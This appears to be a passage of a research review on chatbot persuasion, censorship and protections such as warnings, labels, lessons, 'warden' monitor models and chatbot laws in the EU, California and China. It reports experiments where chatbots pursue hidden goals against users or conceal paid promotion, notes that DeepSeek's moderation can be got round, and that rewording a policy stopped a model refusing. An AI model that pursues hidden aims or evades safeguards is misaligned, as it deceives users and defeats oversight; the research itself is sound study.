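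The Moscow Times' *Россияне начали тратить сотни миллионов на «подпольный» доступ к ИИ после блокировок* (2026) reports that Russian companies were buying access to foreign models through unofficial resellers, whose number had grown from almost none in late 2025 to 50 by August 2026. A Russian AI provider estimated the resellers' monthly turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles, compared with 700 million for legal suppliers. The buyers were businesses and probably wanted better software rather than forbidden news. Chen and Yang's study of students suggests that people with access to such news wouldn't necessarily read it.

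The foreign developers had caused this shortage by blocking Russian users. In *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*, Verpeta (2026) quotes an executive at a Russian AI company who said that ChatGPT and Claude were already off limits in Russia and China, but that their makers didn't always enforce this carefully. Stricter enforcement would leave people there more dependent on chatbots that their governments can influence.

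Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* reports that DeepSeek's model contains extensive information about strikes and labour organising, but its moderation system hides this from people who ask directly. Getting around the moderation takes skill, so the information is most useful to people who already understand AI. A worker who tries it on DeepSeek's own service may also leave a record of what they were looking for. Running an open-weight model on a private computer would avoid the record, but it requires equipment and expertise that most people lack. Chinese open-weight models may be more useful in other authoritarian countries, because they discuss those countries' politics much more readily than China's.

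Knowing about censorship can also make people suspicious. Chen and Yang's newly exposed students came to trust foreign media more and domestic media less. But distrust of a chatbot's origin may not stop it persuading people. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate with GPT-4o. They introduced it as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. People began with less trust in the supposedly Chinese model's intentions, yet it changed their views about as much as the supposedly American one did, even on whether government surveillance is necessary.

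This seems to conflict with the experiment in which a warning about ChatGPT's political bias made it less persuasive. But that warning gave people a specific reason to expect slanted arguments, whereas people who were given only the name of a country had to guess whether the arguments would be slanted. People who have lived with censorship for decades have had many such warnings, and may be much better than Americans at spotting an official line.

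That experience helps only if they recognise the source. A Belarusian who switches off state television may accept the same claim from a foreign chatbot that learned it from state media, because the chatbot's answer doesn't name the outlet she distrusts. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) quotes this concern from the researchers who traced Chinese state media into training data.

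## Protections that have been tested, and the rules in force

People who can't tell that a chatbot's answer came from state propaganda might still be on guard if they knew that someone can instruct a chatbot to take a side. Researchers have tested whether this knowledge protects people, along with labels, lessons and a second chatbot that advises the user. Lawmakers wrote most of the current rules on chatbots before most of these results existed.

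### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that usually argued against their political views. Some participants first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident but "aren't always accurate or balanced". They also read that the models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may "present information in a biased or selective way".

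In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested topics, such as the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but knowing this made no detectable difference.

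The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. The estimated drop was 0.8 points on a hundred-point scale, and a drop of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely.

"Roughly half" may overstate the warning's effect, though. The 48.1% is an average of percentages, one for each topic or style of argument. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the changes in points instead, the warning reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people who saw no warning moved on average. The two methods weight parts of the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain. The warning clearly helped, but the size of its effect is less certain than the 48.1% suggests.

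Orchinik and Rand report no results by AI literacy or education, so it is also unclear whether the people who know least about AI benefited from the warning as much as everyone else. It might help novices more, since a programmer already knows what it says. But the warning is a paragraph of text, and the word "prompted" in it may mean little to someone who has never heard of instructions that users can't see.

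The experiments also did not test whether the warning weakens useful persuasion, such as a chatbot correcting a mistaken belief about a vaccine. It probably would to some extent, because it gives people a reason to doubt any chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about ChatGPT's political bias had that effect. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so nobody knows whether it would still work a month later.

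### Why a label saying "this is AI" does so little

Many rules require a notice that the user is dealing with AI, which is simpler than a warning. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies and attributed it to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference to this effect.

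Education and experience with AI did not change this result, so there is no sign that the label gave less knowledgeable people extra protection. The exception was older people, who found messages less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label.

Earlier findings seem to differ. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several studies in which people thought less of a message once they knew that an AI had written it. However, those studies mostly asked people to rate the message or its source, and a reader can rate a message as unconvincing and still change her mind.

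Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in live conversations and compared them with disclosing the chatbot's aim. A chatbot built on GPT-5.6 Terra argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, using the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the levers experiments. One group saw no label. Another saw the European Union's official AI label on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third saw the same label, plus the position the chatbot would defend and its actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim.

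| What participants saw | Average change in attitude (points) | Share who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The AI label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. It added nothing new, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to a chatbot. The aim and instructions were new information, and people who saw them looked harder for flaws in the arguments.

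A young child might benefit more from the plain label, because she may not know what she is talking to. The label could at least contradict a Character.AI character that claims to be human. But a five-year-old would need to hear it spoken aloud, and knowing that a character is a machine doesn't stop children from worrying about its feelings.

Disclosing the chatbot's aim works only if whoever runs the chatbot is honest. Campaigns have a reason not to be, because participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue for binding disclosures that outsiders can audit. They also warn that people may get used to such notices and stop paying attention.

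Disclosure did much less in an experiment on shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who often read e-books chose one to keep. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. When people used an ordinary search page with the promoted books near the top, 22.4% chose a promoted book. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Warning people about the promotion and marking the books "Sponsored" lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a drop of 12 points, about the largest that fits the data, would leave the figure at more than twice the 20% expected if people chose at random.

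The two results may differ because a voter who learns that a chatbot is trying to change her opinion has a view to defend, whereas a reader who wants a detective novel may not mind that somebody paid to promote it. This is discouraging for efforts to protect children, who are more likely to meet a chatbot that recommends a toy than one that argues about tax.

The researchers also told some chatbots to hide that they were promoting certain books. The share of people who chose a promoted book fell to 40.7%, but hardly anyone could identify which books the chatbot had favoured. A company that ignored a disclosure rule might therefore lose some influence but be hard to catch through users' complaints.

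### A lesson in how models learn

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer form of teaching on 274 American adults. About half spent roughly 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated model answers, and chose the replies that would earn a higher score. Their lesson included examples of manipulative text and emotional appeals. The others watched a video about the history of AI.

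Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no good reason, or recommended "featured" hotels. The lesson made the odds of being persuaded 42% lower. If 50 out of 100 people in the video group had gone along with the chatbot, about 37 out of 100 in the lesson group would have. The result was only narrowly statistically significant, and the payments were imaginary.

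The lesson also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, which averaged 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. But people with higher ratings were not detectably harder to persuade, and the increase in ratings did not explain why the lesson worked. Trust in AI, which fell by similar amounts in both groups, did not explain it either.

The study found no link between AI literacy scores and how easily people were persuaded, which casts some doubt on the claim that low AI literacy makes people vulnerable. If it did, and the lesson worked by raising literacy, people with higher scores should have been harder to persuade. However, the questionnaire relied on self-ratings, so it may have measured literacy poorly. A sample of 274 people divided among three tasks could also have been too small to detect a real link.

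The lesson may instead have worked as a long warning that a chatbot can manipulate people. In that case, knowing how AI works in general would matter less than knowing that someone may have told the chatbot what to argue. Either way, even if a lesson protects people, that doesn't show that ignorance had made them vulnerable. No experiment seems to have compared the lesson with the four-sentence warning, which would be much cheaper to give to a whole country.

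The lesson also seemed to reduce useful persuasion, since fewer people agreed to give to Save the Children. Those who agreed promised more than donors in the video group ($71.81 against $62.54), while those who agreed to the pointless request promised less than their counterparts ($43.18 against $60.82). This might reflect better judgment, but the groups were small and nobody was spending real money.

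### A second model that advises the user

A lesson requires people to notice manipulation themselves. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, used a second model to help. This "warden" reads the conversation as it happens and can send the user a private note after each message, for instance that a financial adviser seems to be pushing one fund. It can't block or change what the first chatbot writes.

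In the experiment, 120 adults made four decisions with a chatbot's help: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could open, which business plan to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the chatbot had a hidden goal that went against the user's interests. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden reduced that rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three tasks, but by only 19 points in hiring, where the difference could be due to chance.

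This is one of the few protections tested for how much it interferes with honest help. When the chatbot had no hidden goal, the warden reduced by 8.6 percentage points the share of people who made the choice the researchers considered right. It sometimes misclassified an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. In the file task, the interference was smaller than it looks, because people often offered the assistant only the files it needed.

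The warden was an older and weaker model than the chatbot it monitored, so a cheap model may be able to protect people from a more capable one. But the participants were fluent in English, had an average age of about 30 and had perfect records on the website that recruited them. A nine-year-old might ignore the warden's notes, or believe them when they wrongly criticise a good tutor. A warden also reads everything the user types, which a teenager might dislike more than the risk of manipulation. Participants rated their trust in the warden 3.9 out of 5, so a warden that misled users could also do harm.

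### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned two kinds of harmful persuasion since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

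That condition excludes most of what the persuasion experiments measured. A voter whose view of a new railway moves by ten points has not obviously been harmed, and process harm alone does not meet the condition. The Act recognises that harm can build up over time, so the ban might cover a companion chatbot that makes a ten-year-old lose an hour of sleep every night. But a regulator would have to link the lost sleep to the chatbot, and research on children has rarely established such a link.

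Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The law does not prescribe a design for this disclosure, but disclosure of this kind made no difference in the British experiment. The EU's separate rules on political advertising are closer to what did work. They require advertisers to name the sponsor and to explain how they use any personal data to target people. Those rules do not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest them as a model.

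California has two laws on companion chatbots, but only the first, SB 243, is in force as of December 2026. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 243 took effect in January and requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

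The second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, though most of its duties begin on 1 July. Companies will have to establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A user's own statement of age probably won't be enough under the state's draft regulations. Companies that admit children must assess the risk of harms such as severe psychological damage before releasing a chatbot, and must submit to independent audits. By default, they must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

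Both laws define a companion chatbot as any system that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, however the company markets it. The definition therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, and this breadth fits the evidence that children confide in chatbots they first used for homework. However, both laws exempt stand-alone voice assistants, which may leave out some devices that the youngest children use.

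Turning off memory may not help much, because repeated use mattered more than personal information in Google DeepMind's five-day experiment with adults. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the new measures also limit chatbot sessions, which may address heavy use more directly. The experiments on warnings, labels and wardens didn't test turning off memory or limiting sessions.

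Congress has been slower. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in late June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). That month, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which deals specifically with chatbots and children's emotional dependence on them, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

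In August, a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, including protections against chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The two chambers must agree on a text before any of this can become law, so for now American children's legal protection depends largely on where they live.

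### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026 and are in some ways the strictest. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Companies must identify minors and move them to a restricted mode with time limits. Parents must be able to see summaries of their children's use and block particular characters.

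The rules also ban emotionally manipulating users of any age into unreasonable decisions against their interests, flattering users excessively, and encouraging dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. That would outlaw many of the pleas and hints that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Unlike the European ban, the rule about leaving does not require proof of significant harm.

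Some Chinese children seem to rely heavily on chatbots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. Xinhua is a state news agency and was explaining a government policy, so the figure warrants some caution.

The rules have gaps too. They exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as study aids and question-and-answer tools, so they may not protect a child who confides in a homework assistant. Elderly users get safety guidance and prominent warnings, but the rules list no special protection for other adults who know little about AI. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service.

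### Developers' own limits

Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The threshold, which King describes as exploratory, covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The test for this threshold is based on Akbulut and colleagues' experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and Google has applied it to Gemini 3 Pro.

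In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would rely instead on its usage rules, its guidance for how models should behave, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic acknowledged the risk from persuasion in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 but made no commitment on it, because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough.

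Thresholds based on severe harm are better suited to a model that could swing an election or defraud thousands of people than to a companion chatbot that makes lonely boys a little lonelier each month, even if a million of them use it.

None of the published manipulation tests described here measured effects on minors. Google tests child safety separately, but that work mainly concerns whether a model's safeguards hold rather than how far the model can sway a child. Akbulut and colleagues measured AI literacy only by self-rating and did not specifically recruit people who scored low. King says the next tests will include audio and video, which would come closer to how young children use AI.

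Developers can run tests more cheaply by having one model try to persuade another, but this is a poor substitute for testing with people. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, where one model tries to get money out of another, GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time. When Fan, Ge and colleagues gave people the same scenario, only 32.4% of those who had watched the history video agreed to pay. If a model is this poor a substitute for adults, it is unlikely to predict what a child would do.

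A small change in wording can also stop a model from refusing. GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for one flat-tax policy in half of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial runs, but complied every time after they slightly reworded the policy.

### When the government is the persuader

Most of these protections depend on someone with power over the chatbot acting against whoever is doing the persuading, and there is usually no such person when a government is doing it. A state that tells a chatbot to praise its leader won't display those instructions on a card, and its courts are unlikely to fine it for leaving them out. Google's threshold applies only to Google's models, and a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

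Chinese law on AI companions both protects users and controls them. The same article bans both emotional manipulation and content that undermines national unity or violates "socialist core values". A companion that makes a user feel guilty for leaving breaks the same article as one that describes a massacre the government denies. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and individual rights among the rules' aims. A 13-year-old in Shanghai may still be better protected than one in Texas from an emotionally manipulative virtual boyfriend, but the rules don't protect her from the state's own messages.

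Safety measures can also make surveillance easier. To identify minors and step in when someone is in danger, Chinese companies must collect users' ages, keep certain logs and monitor conversations for signs of crisis. The police could use the same records to find out who has been asking about a strike. Age checks create some of this risk in democracies too, although independent courts can limit what the authorities do with the data.

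Knowledge is harder for a government to take away. Someone who has learned that people can instruct a chatbot to take sides can apply that to any chatbot, including an official one. Even if schools don't teach this, people could learn it from a foreign broadcast or a relative abroad. It might add little for people who already assume that every official source is slanted. It could help more with a foreign chatbot that repeats state media without naming the source, although that slant may come from the training text rather than from anyone's instructions.

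A warden might also work without the government's help, because a weak model can be enough and some weak models run on a private computer. But if the warden came from a Chinese company, its training might stop it from flagging the government's position. Its only evidence would also be the conversation, so it might miss a slanted answer that was calm, polite and full of true facts. Wachowiak and colleagues tested wardens on hiring and investment decisions, where the researchers knew the better choice, and not on politics under censorship.
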